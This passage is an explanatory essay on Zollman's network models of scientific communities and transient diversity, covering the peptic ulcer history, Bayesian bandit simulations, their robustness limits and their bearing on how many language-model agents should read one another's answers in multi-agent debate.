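# Connectivity and transient diversity in debate among language models

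## What do connectivity and transient diversity mean for scientists and for language models?

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how groups of people come to know things. One of its questions is how much the members of a research community should see of one another's work while a problem is still open. In computer simulations from the 2000s, communities whose members saw fewer of one another's results settled on the truth more often for some problems, though they took longer. This is surprising because one would expect more evidence to improve judgment.

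Engineers who work with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now face a version of this question. Several copies of a model can answer the same problem, read one another's answers and revise their own. The designer has to decide which copies read which, and most designers let every copy read all the others.

### A theory that researchers dropped too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used the history of peptic ulcers, open sores in the stomach or upper gut, to illustrate what can go wrong when a community agrees too quickly. From the nineteenth century on, doctors had two leading explanations, excess stomach acid and bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people in which he found no bacteria in the stomach lining. His staining method was unsuitable for the spiral bacteria at issue, but the study was influential, and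 research concentrated on acid for about three decades. Then Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that turned out to be the main cause of the disease. In Zollman's view, each doctor who gave up on bacteria after reading Palmer acted reasonably, but the community went wrong because so many doctors had read the same study.

The bacterial theory of ulcers had been nearly abandoned before Palmer published, at least in the English-language journals. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them in passing, while 145 mentioned acid. Bacteriologists had earlier blamed the wrong microbes, and other researchers could not reproduce their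 findings. Surgeons, meanwhile, were having success with an operation that cut the nerve responsible for acid secretion. The ulcer case is still a good example of *premature convergence*, meaning agreement that comes before the better option has had a fair test, but it is poor evidence that too much communication was the cause.

A community needs *transient diversity*, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the rival options and then gives way to agreement. If the disagreement never ended, it would do harm too. A doctor who went on prescribing only antacids after the case for *H. pylori* was established would be failing patients. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, an online glossary entry, quotes Zollman as saying that the diversity should last "long enough so that individuals do not discard theories too quickly", yet not so long that the group fails to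 settle on one course of action. The definition doesn't give a number of months or experiments, and the right length presumably depends on how hard the rivals are to tell apart.

### Drawing a community as a network

One way to prolong disagreement among scientists is to let each of them see fewer of the others' results. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* models a research community as an *epistemic network*, in which each point is a scientist and a link joins any two scientists who see each other's results.

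Picture six researchers, A to F, at a round table, with a string between any two who share results. If each holds a string only to the neighbour on the left and the neighbour on the right, there are six strings, and the network is a *cycle*. If everyone holds a string to everyone else, there are fifteen, and the network is *complete*. The *density* of a network is the share of all possible links that are present:

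D = 2E / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of members and E the number of links. Each member could link to N − 1 others, and multiplying by N counts every pair twice, so N(N − 1)/2 links are possible. For the cycle of six, the density is D = (2 × 6)/(6 × 5) = 2/5. D is 1 for a complete network and 0 for a network with no links. A cycle always has as many links as members, so its density is 2/(N − 1), which falls as the group grows. A cycle of 21 people, for example, has a density of 0.1.

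Density doesn't measure how many steps separate two people. In the cycle, A's results reach B in one step, C in two, and D, seated opposite A, in three. The *average path length* is the mean of these distances over all pairs. The table gives it for four ways of linking six people.

| Network of six | Links | Density | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line (a cycle with one string cut) | 5 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
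| Star (one member linked to all the others) | 5 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Cycle | 6 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| Complete network | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The line and the star have the same density, but in the star nobody is more than two steps from anybody else, and all news passes through the person in the middle. Sparse networks usually spread news slowly, but two equally sparse networks can spread a misleading result at quite different speeds.

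### Groups of language models

A language model builds its reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so it may answer the same question differently each time. The simplest group method, *self-consistency*, uses this variation. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022. The user asks one model the same question several times, requesting step-by-step reasoning each time, then takes the most common final answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. The model makes each attempt without seeing the others.

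A majority vote over several attempts can be more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model makes five independent attempts at it. If each attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time. If the chance is only 40 percent, the majority is right only about 32 percent of the time. And if all five attempts always go wrong together, voting does not improve accuracy. This problem, *correlated errors*, is a reason to ask different models, such as a GPT, a Claude and a Llama model, once each and take the majority answer. Whether different models' errors really are more independent has to be measured.

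*Multi-agent debate* adds reading. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, credit Du and colleagues (2023) with introducing it and describe a typical version in three steps:

1. Each agent, meaning one running instance of a model, answers the question independently. Random sampling makes the answers vary.
2. In the next round each agent receives the previous answers of the agents it has links to, and uses them to criticise or refine its own. All agents do this at the same time, and the step can repeat over several rounds.
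3. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority decides.

Suppose six agents sit at the same round table. A, B and C first answer 12, D and E answer 15, and F answers 9. The correct answer is 15. In a complete network, everyone can immediately see that 12 is the most popular answer. In a cycle, E reads only D and F, so it sees no 12 in the second round. It can see one in the third round at the earliest, and only if D or F has switched. This delay gives the correct answer some protection, but it can protect mistakes too. B reads only A and C, who both answered 12, so it sees only agreement with its own error. Good corrections, like popular mistakes, move at most one link per round.

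Designers have mostly not used this option. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. In 72.2 percent of the designs, every agent could read every other, though this figure includes two-agent debates, which have only one pair to link. Debates among copies of a single model appeared in 81.5 percent of designs. Among the 97 designs with a formal rule for reaching the final answer, majority vote was the most common, at 46.4 percent. The search for studies ended in July 2025, so the percentages cover the field's first two and a half years. Motger and colleagues conclude that the standard pattern came from convention rather than systematic comparison.

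### One scale for who reads whom

These methods fit into one framework. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents by a number of rounds and a square grid of numbers, with a row and a column for each agent. A zero in the grid means two agents exchange no messages, a plus one marks a friendly connection, and a minus one marks an unfriendly one. Unfriendly connections cover methods that tell some agents to disagree on purpose.

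Self-consistency corresponds to a grid in which each agent sees only its own earlier response, so the density is 0. Voting across different models also has a density of 0. In Mixture-of-Agents, each agent reads the outputs of all agents from the previous round. Every connection is present and friendly, and the density is 1. El and colleagues count other choices of grid and number of rounds as debate. The standard form of debate that Li and colleagues describe also has a density of 1, while their sparsest six-agent version, the cycle, has a density of 2/5. *Sparse debate* is any version in which each agent reads only some of the others.

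Links in Zollman's drawings run both ways, but links between models can run in only one direction. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, notes that the most rigorous descriptions use arrows to show which models can see which others' output. N models can have up to N(N − 1) arrows between them, twice the possible number of two-way links, so density is the number of arrows divided by N(N − 1).

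The scale also separates the choice of links from the choice of models, two decisions that are easy to confuse. A designer who wants more disagreement can remove links, or keep every link and replace some of the copies with different models. Self-consistency and a vote across three companies' models have the same density, so any difference in their results must come from the models in each group.

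### A different kind of debate

AI researchers also use the word "debate" in a second sense, which the scale does not fit well. In *oversight debate*, debaters argue for opposed answers before a judge that is weaker or less well informed than they are. Researchers hope the judge can use these arguments to supervise work it could not check alone. Motger and colleagues describe one such design by Chen and colleagues, in which one expert debater argues for the correct answer and another for the strongest incorrect one before a non-expert judge.

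In multi-agent debate, disagreement arises by chance or from differences between models, and any agent may abandon its answer as soon as it reads a better one. In oversight debate, the organiser assigns the debaters opposing sides, which they keep until the verdict. Nobody expects them to converge, because the purpose is to inform the judge.

Oversight debate differs from cooperative problem-solving in that the debaters take opposed positions and there is a gap in ability or knowledge between them and the judge. The presence of a judge is not enough to tell the two apart. A judge makes the final decision in 39.1 percent of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, but some of these judges merely combine or choose among the answers of agents that were trying to solve the problem together.

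### The question for groups of models

Zollman found that less connected groups of scientists were more reliable but slower to agree. With language models, removing links also reduces how much text the agents read in each round. In a complete network of six agents, each reads five answers, for a total of thirty readings per round. In a cycle, each reads two, for a total of twelve. Operators commonly pay by the amount of text a model processes, so removing links makes each round cheaper, even if the group then needs more rounds to agree.

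The analogy with scientists is loose in at least two ways. Linked scientists in Zollman's model share the results of new experiments, whereas debating models usually share an answer and an argument for it. Zollman also counts a community as successful when all its members come to believe in the better option, but models that end their debate with a vote need only a correct plurality. The vote ends any remaining diversity, whether or not the models have finished weighing the alternatives.

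Who reads whom matters in groups of models. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) reports experiments that varied only the network and kept the agents, their first answers, the tasks and the amount of interaction fixed. Diversity fell in every network as the agents interacted, but along different paths. The network also affected how fast information spread and how much influence became concentrated in a few agents. Whether interaction helped or harmed depended on which agents and which pieces of information the network amplified, not on the concentration of influence alone.

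## Why can scientists who share fewer results reach the truth more often?

The model behind Zollman's result comes from economics. In *Learning from Neighbors* (1996; journal version 1998), Bala and Goyal studied people who must choose repeatedly between options of unknown value and who learn from their own experience and that of a few neighbours. Zollman treated the people as scientists and the options as rival methods or treatments. He relied on simulation because an experimenter might rearrange the contacts among five or ten people but would struggle to do so with thousands (Zollman, 2025).

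### A known drug and an uncertain one

Mathematicians call this kind of choice a *bandit problem*, after a nickname for slot machines. A gambler choosing between two machines can learn how often each one pays only by playing it, and every coin spent on the worse machine is a loss. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain Zollman's version with a medical example. Doctors know that an old drug, A, works half the time. A new drug, B, works slightly more often, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A.

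Each doctor has a *credence*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability, in her opinion, that B is the better drug. Every round has three steps:

1. A doctor whose credence is above 0.5 prescribes B to a batch of patients. The others prescribe A.
2. Each doctor counts her successes.
3. Each doctor looks at her own results and those of the doctors she has links to, and revises her credence by Bayes' rule.

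Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the credence divided by one minus the credence. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the observed results if B is better and divided by their probability if B is worse. Zollman stops a simulation when every doctor uses A, or when every doctor's credence in B exceeds 0.9999.

The doctors are simpler than real ones. They never prescribe B just to learn more about it, and they infer nothing from their colleagues' choices, although a colleague who sticks with B after a bad batch has probably seen good results elsewhere. Bala and Goyal made both assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable.

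Doctors can learn about B only by prescribing it, because A works half the time whether B is better or worse. Once they all prescribe A, they get no more evidence about B, so their credences stop changing and none of them ever goes back to B. If B is the worse drug, the doctors prescribing it keep collecting evidence against it until they stop. The only permanent error in the model is therefore to give up on B when B is better. Zollman notes that this problem would disappear if scientists received evidence about both options whatever they worked on, or if work on the old treatment also taught them something about the new one.

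### What one unlucky batch can do

Suppose B works either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time. If a doctor gives it to n patients and s of them recover, the odds that B is better change by a factor of

(0.6/0.4)^s × (0.4/0.6)^(n − s) = 1.5^(2s − n)

Three recoveries in ten patients give a likelihood ratio of 1.5^(−4), or about 0.2. A drug that works 60 percent of the time does this badly or worse in about one in eighteen batches of ten patients. If a doctor starts with a credence of 0.6, this result lowers her odds from 1.5 to about 0.3 and her credence to 0.23, so she stops prescribing B. She would continue only if her credence had started above about 0.83.

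Now six doctors sit at a round table, all leaning towards B by different amounts. In the first round, doctor 1 has the unlucky batch. The other five each see five recoveries in ten, which leaves the odds unchanged. After that, every batch of B brings six recoveries, the average for a drug of this quality, and multiplies the odds by 2.25.

| Doctor | Credence at start | Complete network, after round 1 | Cycle, after round 1 | Cycle, after round 2 |
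|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

In the complete network, everyone sees the unlucky batch, all six credences drop below 0.5, and all six doctors stop prescribing B, the better drug, after one round. In the cycle, only doctor 1 and her two neighbours see it. Doctors 3, 4 and 5 keep prescribing B, and their results persuade doctors 2 and 6 to return to it after the second round. Doctor 1 sees no new evidence about B in that round, because both her neighbours have stopped using it. She sees two good batches in the third and returns to a credence of 0.60.

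A complete network spreads good results as widely as bad ones. If the other five doctors had each seen six recoveries in the first round, their results would have outweighed the bad batch and all six would have kept testing B. Full sharing goes wrong when the combined results of a round are misleading, which happens more easily when few people are still testing B. In an example of Zollman's, only two of four researchers favour the new treatment, with credences of 0.51 and 0.66. Both get mildly discouraging results, which has a 16 percent chance of happening even though the treatment is better. After all four share their results, the most optimistic researcher's credence has fallen from 0.66 to 0.46, and nobody tests the treatment again. If she had seen only her own result, her credence would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

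In a complete network, all members see the same evidence, so the group keeps using B as long as its most optimistic member favours it. If B is better and she starts with a credence c above 0.5, the chance that unlucky results ever lower her credence to 0.5 is at most (1 − c)/c, which is a quarter for a credence of 0.8 and a ninth for 0.9. This is because the odds against B are a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. The odds start at (1 − c)/c, can't go below zero, and must reach 1 for her to quit. If they reached 1 with a probability greater than (1 − c)/c, their average would rise above its starting value, which can't happen in a martingale. For six doctors with starting credences drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the risk of abandoning B averages at most 19 percent.

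### Why separate neighbourhoods help

A sparse network is less dependent on a single run of luck. Bala and Goyal showed this for an infinite line of people who each see only the person on either side. Two people far enough apart on the line have no neighbours in common, so bad luck around one of them says nothing about luck around the other. Suppose that k such people are optimistic enough about B that each has at least a probability λ of never being discouraged from it. Then the probability that all of them give up is at most

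(1 − λ)^k

If λ is 0.3, the probability that ten such people all give up is less than 3 percent, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of people grows. Bala and Goyal also proved that in a connected network, where a chain of links joins any two members, everybody ends up with equally good results in the long run. One person who keeps using the better option is enough, because the others eventually find out. Disagreement is therefore temporary in this model, as long as nobody is cut off completely.

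Bala and Goyal then added a "Royal Family" of five people whose results everyone can see. Each person tries an option once per round, and everyone begins with a mild preference for B. If B fails for all five royals in the first round, every person on the line sees those five failures and at most three successes, one of her own and one from each neighbour. Everyone then switches to A permanently. If B works 60 percent of the time, this happens with probability 0.4^5, or about 1 percent, and adding more people doesn't reduce it. Without the royals, the probability that the group ends up with the wrong option is zero.

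### From infinite lines to small groups

Real research communities are finite, and a royal family both adds links and gives a few people unusual influence. Zollman separated these effects by comparing the cycle, the complete network, and the *wheel*, each with three to ten scientists. The wheel is a cycle in which one member is also linked to everyone else, like a royal family of one. He gave the scientists random starting credences, made B the better option, and ran each simulation 10,000 times.

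The task was very hard. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, B, the better option, succeeded 50.1 percent of the time, and the scientists thought its rate was either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. Each scientist ran 1,000 trials per round. At a rate of 50.1 percent, about 46 percent of these batches contain fewer than 500 successes and so count as evidence against B.

Scientists in the cycle reached the truth most often at every group size, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. Everyone in a complete network is equally central, so unequal influence can't explain its poor record. As Zollman says, the exact success rates mean little because they depend on how far apart the two options are. He believed the three networks would rank in the same order at any setting, but Rosenstock and colleagues later found a noticeable difference only in a narrow range of difficult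 problems.

Three networks could be special cases, so Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six scientists, again 10,000 times each. Among the networks of six, density predicted success better than any other common measure, and groups with fewer links found the truth more often. The only other measure that improved the prediction much was *clustering*, the extent to which a scientist's neighbours are also linked to one another, and less clustering was better. This fits the argument about separate neighbourhoods, since tightly clustered colleagues see much the same evidence. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two.

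Success did not correlate with how unequally the links were distributed. But in the model in Sadler's *Innovation adoption and collective experimentation* (2020), which also has short-sighted learners on a network, outcomes are more volatile when the network is dense or centralised. The results may differ because six people are too few for a central figure to do much harm.

To find the mechanism, Zollman compared 100 runs of the complete six-person network with 100 runs of the most reliable one. After disappointing results for B, about four times as many scientists changed their choice in the complete network. When only one scientist was testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. Only one new piece of evidence arrives in either network at that point, so the difference must lie in the scientists' credences, which were closer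 to 0.5 in the complete network and therefore easier to push below it. A hundred runs is a small sample compared with the 10,000 used elsewhere, but both figures fit the idea that unlucky results affect fewer scientists in sparse networks.

### The price in time

Sparse networks also slow the spread of accurate results, so they tend to take longer to reach the truth. Among six-person networks, success rates ranged from roughly 80 to 90 percent, while the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. The five fastest networks were all complete or missing at most three links. Among the most reliable networks, a small gain in accuracy sometimes required much more time. The difference in speed was greater in larger groups, because complete networks became faster as they grew while cycles and wheels became slower.

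When the old option is better, the group can't get stuck on the new option, B, so every network reaches the right answer and dense networks reach it sooner. Cutting links therefore slows a community on every problem, but makes it more likely to reach the right answer only when the new option is better.

Zollman favours limited sharing when accuracy matters more than speed, provided that nobody is cut off entirely. He favours more links between scientists when speed matters or when the first estimates are probably close to the truth. The choice is uncomfortable in medicine because patients receive the worse treatment until the question is settled.

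*Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) replaces scientists who never think ahead with people who plan for the future and reason correctly about what others are likely to do. In its model, a new technology is either good or useless, and a single success proves that it is good. People see their neighbours' successes but not their efforts. Planning ahead gives them a reason to let others do the experimenting. In a complete network, the whole group experiments only as much as one person would alone, so adding members speeds up learning but does not increase what the group finds out. In a line, people experiment long enough to learn the truth eventually, but news of a success spreads slowly.

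Total information therefore still falls as density rises, but for a different reason. Zollman's scientists stop testing because sharing unlucky results has misled them, whereas these people stop because they expect to benefit from somebody else's work. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also measured how well off people were, taking into account the effort of experimenting and the time spent waiting. By that measure, the best large networks had intermediate density, with few enough links to keep people experimenting and enough to spread a discovery quickly. Their result supports limiting communication to a moderate level.

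### Reasonable people in an unreasonable group

Like the ulcer doctors in Zollman's account, the scientists in his model each act reasonably, but the group can still go wrong. *Communication and Diversity* (2014), a set of lecture slides on the model, suggests that this conflict may come from holding individuals and groups to different standards. Individuals need only act sensibly on their current beliefs, while the group must end up with the best option. A scientist can meet the first standard and still be wrong, so it is less surprising that a whole group can too.

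The philosopher Philip Kitcher had proposed another way to keep scientists working on rival theories, by rewarding those who chose the less popular one. Some would then pursue a theory they thought was false, hoping for a large prize if it turned out to be true. Zollman's scientists don't need this incentive because they sincerely disagree, having seen different results, and each works on the option she believes in.

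### Stubbornness as a substitute

In 2010 Zollman published a second version of the model, in which scientists are unsure about both options and consider every possible success rate instead of just two. For each option a scientist has two positive numbers, α and β, which work like remembered successes and failures. The slides give the arithmetic. She expects the option to succeed at the rate α/(α + β), and after s successes in n new trials she expects

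(α + s)/(α + β + n)

A belief of this form is called a *beta distribution*. The ratio of α to β determines her estimate, and their size determines how firmly she holds it. Two scientists might both expect a drug to work 75 percent of the time, one with α = 3 and β = 1, the other with α = 300 and β = 100. If both then see three successes in ten trials, the first lowers her estimate to 43 percent and the second to 74 percent. If the alternative works half the time, the first scientist drops the drug immediately, while the second would need more than fifty such batches in a row before dropping it.

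Zollman first drew α and β at random between 0 and 4, so that opinions changed easily, and stopped each run after 10,000 rounds. Sparse networks were again more reliable. He then tried much larger values in groups of seven. Values of up to 1,000 gave much the same results. With a maximum of around 3,000, the cycle, the wheel and the complete network did about equally well. Above that, the order reversed and the complete network was clearly the best.

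Stubborn scientists don't abandon an option after a few bad batches of results, so sharing those results with everybody does little harm. But a stubborn scientist who starts out wrong needs a great deal of evidence to change her mind. Suppose she expects an option to work 20 percent of the time, with α = 1,400 and β = 5,600, when it really works half the time. The two options in these simulations differed by a tenth of a percentage point, and she needs about 2.1 million trials to bring her estimate that close to the truth. If all seven members of a complete network test the option, with 1,000 trials each per round, she sees enough trials in about 300 rounds. In a cycle where only one of her neighbours tests it, she needs about 2,100 rounds, and her other neighbour may see no results for the option until she changes her mind and tests it.

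Many of the stubborn cycles had still not agreed when the simulation stopped, and Zollman counted these as failures. Some would presumably have reached the truth with more time, so the result depends partly on where he set the limit, although needing more than 10,000 rounds of experiments to settle a question is also a problem. Sparse links and firm opinions can each keep disagreement going for long enough, but together they keep it going for too long. Zollman suggested that a few scientists who stubbornly believed bacteria caused ulcers might have done as much good as a smaller readership for Palmer's study.

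Stubbornness has the advantage that everyone can still see all the results. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compare it with other influences on how groups choose between theories: network density, the size of the community, how its members learn, and weak ties between its parts. They conclude that cutting links is one of several ways to avoid premature convergence.

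The kind of stubbornness matters. Zollman's scientists hold strong opinions but give every result full weight, so enough evidence will change their minds. People with confirmation bias resist evidence that contradicts what they already believe. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) adds this bias to the Bala–Goyal model and finds that some of it might help a group learn, but too much stops people from giving up bad beliefs, and the group stays polarised and fails to learn.

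## When does the advantage of sparse networks disappear in the models?

Zollman's scientists chose between two drugs whose success rates differed by a tenth of a percentage point. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulation to find out how much his result depends on settings like this. They varied the success rate of B, the better drug, from 50.1 to 70 percent, the size of the group from 4 to 100 scientists, and the number of trials each scientist ran per round from one to several thousand. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each combination. They defined the *Zollman effect* as the share of runs in which the cycle reaches the truth minus the share in which the complete network does.

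### Hard problems, small groups and little data

With ten scientists, 1,000 trials each per round and B succeeding 50.1 percent of the time, the cycle reaches the truth in about 97 percent of runs and the complete network in about 89 percent. Rosenstock and colleagues found that this gap shrinks to less than 2 percentage points when B succeeds 51 percent of the time and disappears at 52.5 percent and above. The gap closes because the complete network almost never fails at these higher rates, while the cycle works as well as before.

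Misleading results quickly become rare as the drugs become easier to tell apart. In the table, a result counts as misleading if B succeeds in fewer than half of the trials.

| B's true success rate | Chance that one scientist's 1,000 trials mislead | Chance that ten scientists' pooled trials mislead | Effect of one average batch on the odds that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 42% | multiplied by 1.008 |
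| 51% | 25% | 2% | multiplied by 2.2 |
| 52.5% | 5% | less than one in a million | multiplied by about 150 |

Pooling ten batches hardly reduces the risk at 50.1 percent, but at 51 percent it cuts the risk from one in four to about one in fifty, so a scientist who sees everybody's results faces a much lower risk than one who sees only her neighbours'.

The effect also shrinks as groups grow, because a complete network depends on its most optimistic member and a larger group is likely to contain a more optimistic one. If starting credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging the limit of (1 − c)/c over the possible values of the highest credence among N scientists gives a risk of at most

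(1 − 1/2^(N − 1)) / (N − 1)

This gives the earlier figure of 19 percent for six scientists, 11 percent for ten and 1 percent for a hundred. Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations of 100 scientists, with B at 50.1 percent, fit the last figure well. Scientists in the complete network reached the truth in 99.12 percent of runs, and those in the cycle did so in every run. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as many as the complete network's 20.

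The advantage of sparse networks is larger when scientists collect data in small batches. Rosenstock and colleagues showed this with ten scientists and a 51 percent success rate for B, a setting with almost no advantage at 1,000 trials per round. Scientists need roughly the same total amount of data to settle the question whatever the batch size, so those with small batches reconsider more often and have more chances to abandon B during a run of bad luck.

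The martingale argument explains why difficulty and batch size work in the same way. Similar drugs and small batches both make evidence come in small steps. When B is better, the average of the odds against it can't change. If the steps are small, a scientist who quits does so when the odds against B are barely past even, and her risk of quitting is close to the limit of (1 − c)/c. If the steps are large, the odds can be well past even when she quits. If they average ten to one at that point, her risk of quitting must be a tenth of that limit, or the average would rise.

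Cutting links therefore helps only when good data are scarce, and it would be odd to advise scientists to share less then. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as having scientists keep investigating both options, or requiring a minimum amount of data before anybody accepts or rejects a theory. The minimum would have to depend on the problem. Reducing the chance of a misleading total to 5 percent takes about 1,100 trials if B succeeds 52.5 percent of the time, but about 680,000 if it succeeds 50.1 percent of the time. Ten scientists who all tested B and shared everything would collect 680,000 trials in 68 rounds.

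We don't know how often real research meets these conditions. In a February 2016 draft, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they say only that their results should lower confidence in the effect to some degree, because nobody knows which settings match which real communities. This caution seems right. The effect is absent from most of the range they tested, but they didn't draw that range from a sample of real scientific problems. Scientists settle easy questions quickly, so the questions they are still arguing about are probably harder than average.

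Zollman has since accepted the main point. In the handbook chapter *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), he cites Rosenstock and colleagues when he writes that the value of diversity "depends critically on the difficulty of the problem". He says people will probably solve easy problems alone, so maintaining a variety of opinions gains them little. He still lists sparse networks among the ways to help a group with a hard problem.

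### Scientists who keep exploring

The scientists in Zollman's original model get stuck because they never test an option they think is worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) drop this assumption in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*. In their simulations, groups of eight scientists choose between a safe option that always yields 0 and a risky one that yields 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9. Each scientist usually takes whichever option has done better in the results she has seen, but with a fixed probability ε she tries the other one.

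Cycles earn more on average than complete networks when ε is low, and less when it is high. Rosenstock and colleagues reproduced both results, using an ε of 0.05 for the cautious scientists and 0.35 for the adventurous ones. In their version, each scientist tried her chosen option 50 times per round. The risky option averages less than zero in about 22 percent of batches of that size, so it can easily look worse than the safe one.

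Suppose that after some bad batches all eight scientists have returned to the safe option. The chance that at least one of them tries the risky option in the next round is 34 percent when ε is 0.05 and 97 percent when ε is 0.35. At the higher rate, the remaining problem is to spread the new evidence. In a complete network everybody sees it immediately, but in a cycle each scientist sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours, so her chance of seeing new evidence that round is only 73 percent. Because exploration already protects the group from giving up too early, the extra links do more good than harm.

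Rosenstock and colleagues also made the risky option easier to recognise by raising its average payoff from 1 to as much as 4 or reducing its standard deviation from 9 to 3. This shrank both the cycle's advantage among cautious scientists and the complete network's advantage among adventurous ones. The choice of network again mattered mainly for hard problems.

A person who explores gives up time to try an option that looks worse, while everyone she shares results with gains from what she learns. Zollman therefore calls exploration a type of public good, which individuals may supply too little of. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that science left to itself can be inefficient, and that encouraging unpopular, risky research would sometimes improve the outcome.

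The danger of dense networks also depends on scientists' opinions determining which evidence they collect next. Zollman's chapter covers other models, in which people only combine their existing opinions, by repeatedly averaging their neighbours' views or adopting the majority view among them. If everyone is equally reliable at the start, the majority comes closest to the truth in networks where all members have the same number of links, such as the cycle and the complete network. Groups in these models go wrong because a few well-connected people have too much influence, and removing links evenly does not fix that.

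### A member who pushes a fixed conclusion

The scientists in these models all report their results honestly. Holman and Bruner (2015) added biased members who try to win the community over to their own view. Rosenstock and colleagues report that connected networks did better than sparse ones in this model.

The six doctors at the round table show why this can happen. Suppose B cures 60 percent of patients. Five honest doctors all prescribe it, and each sees six recoveries in ten patients every round. The sixth works for a competitor and always reports three in ten. Each honest batch multiplies the odds that B is better by a factor of 2.25, and the biased doctor's report multiplies them by about 0.2. In the cycle, a doctor sitting next to him sees his report and two honest batches, her own and her other neighbor's. These cancel exactly, so her odds never change. In the complete network, every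 honest doctor sees five honest batches along with his report, and the odds rise more than elevenfold each round.

More links help here because most reports are honest. If three of the six doctors were biased in this way, their reports would outweigh the honest ones in a complete network and mislead everyone. In a cycle with the three biased doctors next to each other, one honest doctor would still see only honest results. *A social defense of strategic epistemic isolation* similarly argues that voluntary isolation by some members can support a group's progress, and may even be necessary when bad information is widespread. Whether adding links helps against propaganda therefore depends on how much of the communication is propaganda.

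### When theories consist of arguments

A bandit problem reduces a theory to a single success rate. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2019) uses a richer model, in which a theory is a branching set of arguments that scientists discover one at a time. An argument in one theory can attack an argument in another. The attacked argument still stands if its own theory contains a sound reply.

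In the ulcer debate, for example, one argument is that bacteria live in the stomach and cause ulcers. Palmer's failure to find bacteria there attacks this argument. The discovery that his stain was unsuitable for spiral bacteria attacks Palmer's argument and so defends the bacterial one. A scientist who stops after reading Palmer will reject a sound argument because she hasn't found its defence. In the model, the best theory has a defence against every attack, but scientists have to keep working on the theory to find all its defences.

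Each argument takes 30 days of research to explore fully. Scientists work in teams of five that share what they know every five days, and representatives carry news between teams. Every so often, scientists compare the theories and may switch to another one. Borg and colleagues tried four ways of comparing theories, which differ in how they count the arguments that stand and the unanswered attacks. They also tested two kinds of caution, in which scientists switch only after a rival theory has looked better for some time, or only if it is better by a clear margin.

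Frey and Šešelja found earlier that caution helps in a model based on Zollman's. In the argument-based model, caution helped only fully connected communities, and only when scientists preferred the theory with the larger body of well-defended research. It made no difference or did harm when scientists compared theories in other ways or when communities had fewer links. Diversity was clearly associated with efficient inquiry only when scientists had that preference. Borg and colleagues conclude that transient diversity is sometimes not the main reason a community succeeds, and that what helps a community depends heavily on the model.

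One likely reason for the difference is that exploring an argument also reveals its attacks on rival theories. Scientists working on one theory therefore learn something about the others, a condition under which Zollman expected his problem to disappear. Zollman also reports in his chapter that, in earlier versions of the argument-based model, the value of communication depended partly on whether scientists were willing to share criticism of the theory they were working on.

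### Other ways to keep rivals alive

The claim that holds up best is that groups with hard problems need transient diversity, whatever produces it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Pérez Velilla, Werling and Smaldino, 2024) reviews six families of models from philosophy, economics, management, biology and other fields. Besides sparse networks, the mechanisms that improved solutions included varied starting ideas, different search habits, infrequent contact, copying errors, reluctance to switch and mild distrust of outsiders. All of them delay agreement, so groups take longer to reach a better solution.

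Pérez Velilla and colleagues argue that any mechanism that prolongs transient diversity will improve the final solution, with exceptions including problems simple enough to solve by trial and error and groups whose members want different things. Even with these exceptions, the claim is too strong given the results of Borg and colleagues, whose kind of model is not among the six families. The models in the review also assume that people can compare two solutions directly and agree on which is better, but scientists choosing between theories often disagree about which is better.

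The effects of the mechanisms that maintain diversity also aren't simply additive. Pérez Velilla and colleagues note several studies in which well-connected networks did better than sparse ones once something else was maintaining diversity. Zollman's model of stubborn scientists and Kummerfeld and Zollman's model of adventurous ones both fit this pattern.

Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, found another way to make dense networks safer. In her model, scientists search for a good research approach, described by twenty yes-or-no choices about things like methods and instruments. There are more than a million possible approaches, and the value of one choice can depend on several others. A scientist who changes one choice at a time and keeps only improvements may get stuck at an approach that no single change can improve, even though much better ones exist. To reach those, she has to copy someone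 who started from a different approach.

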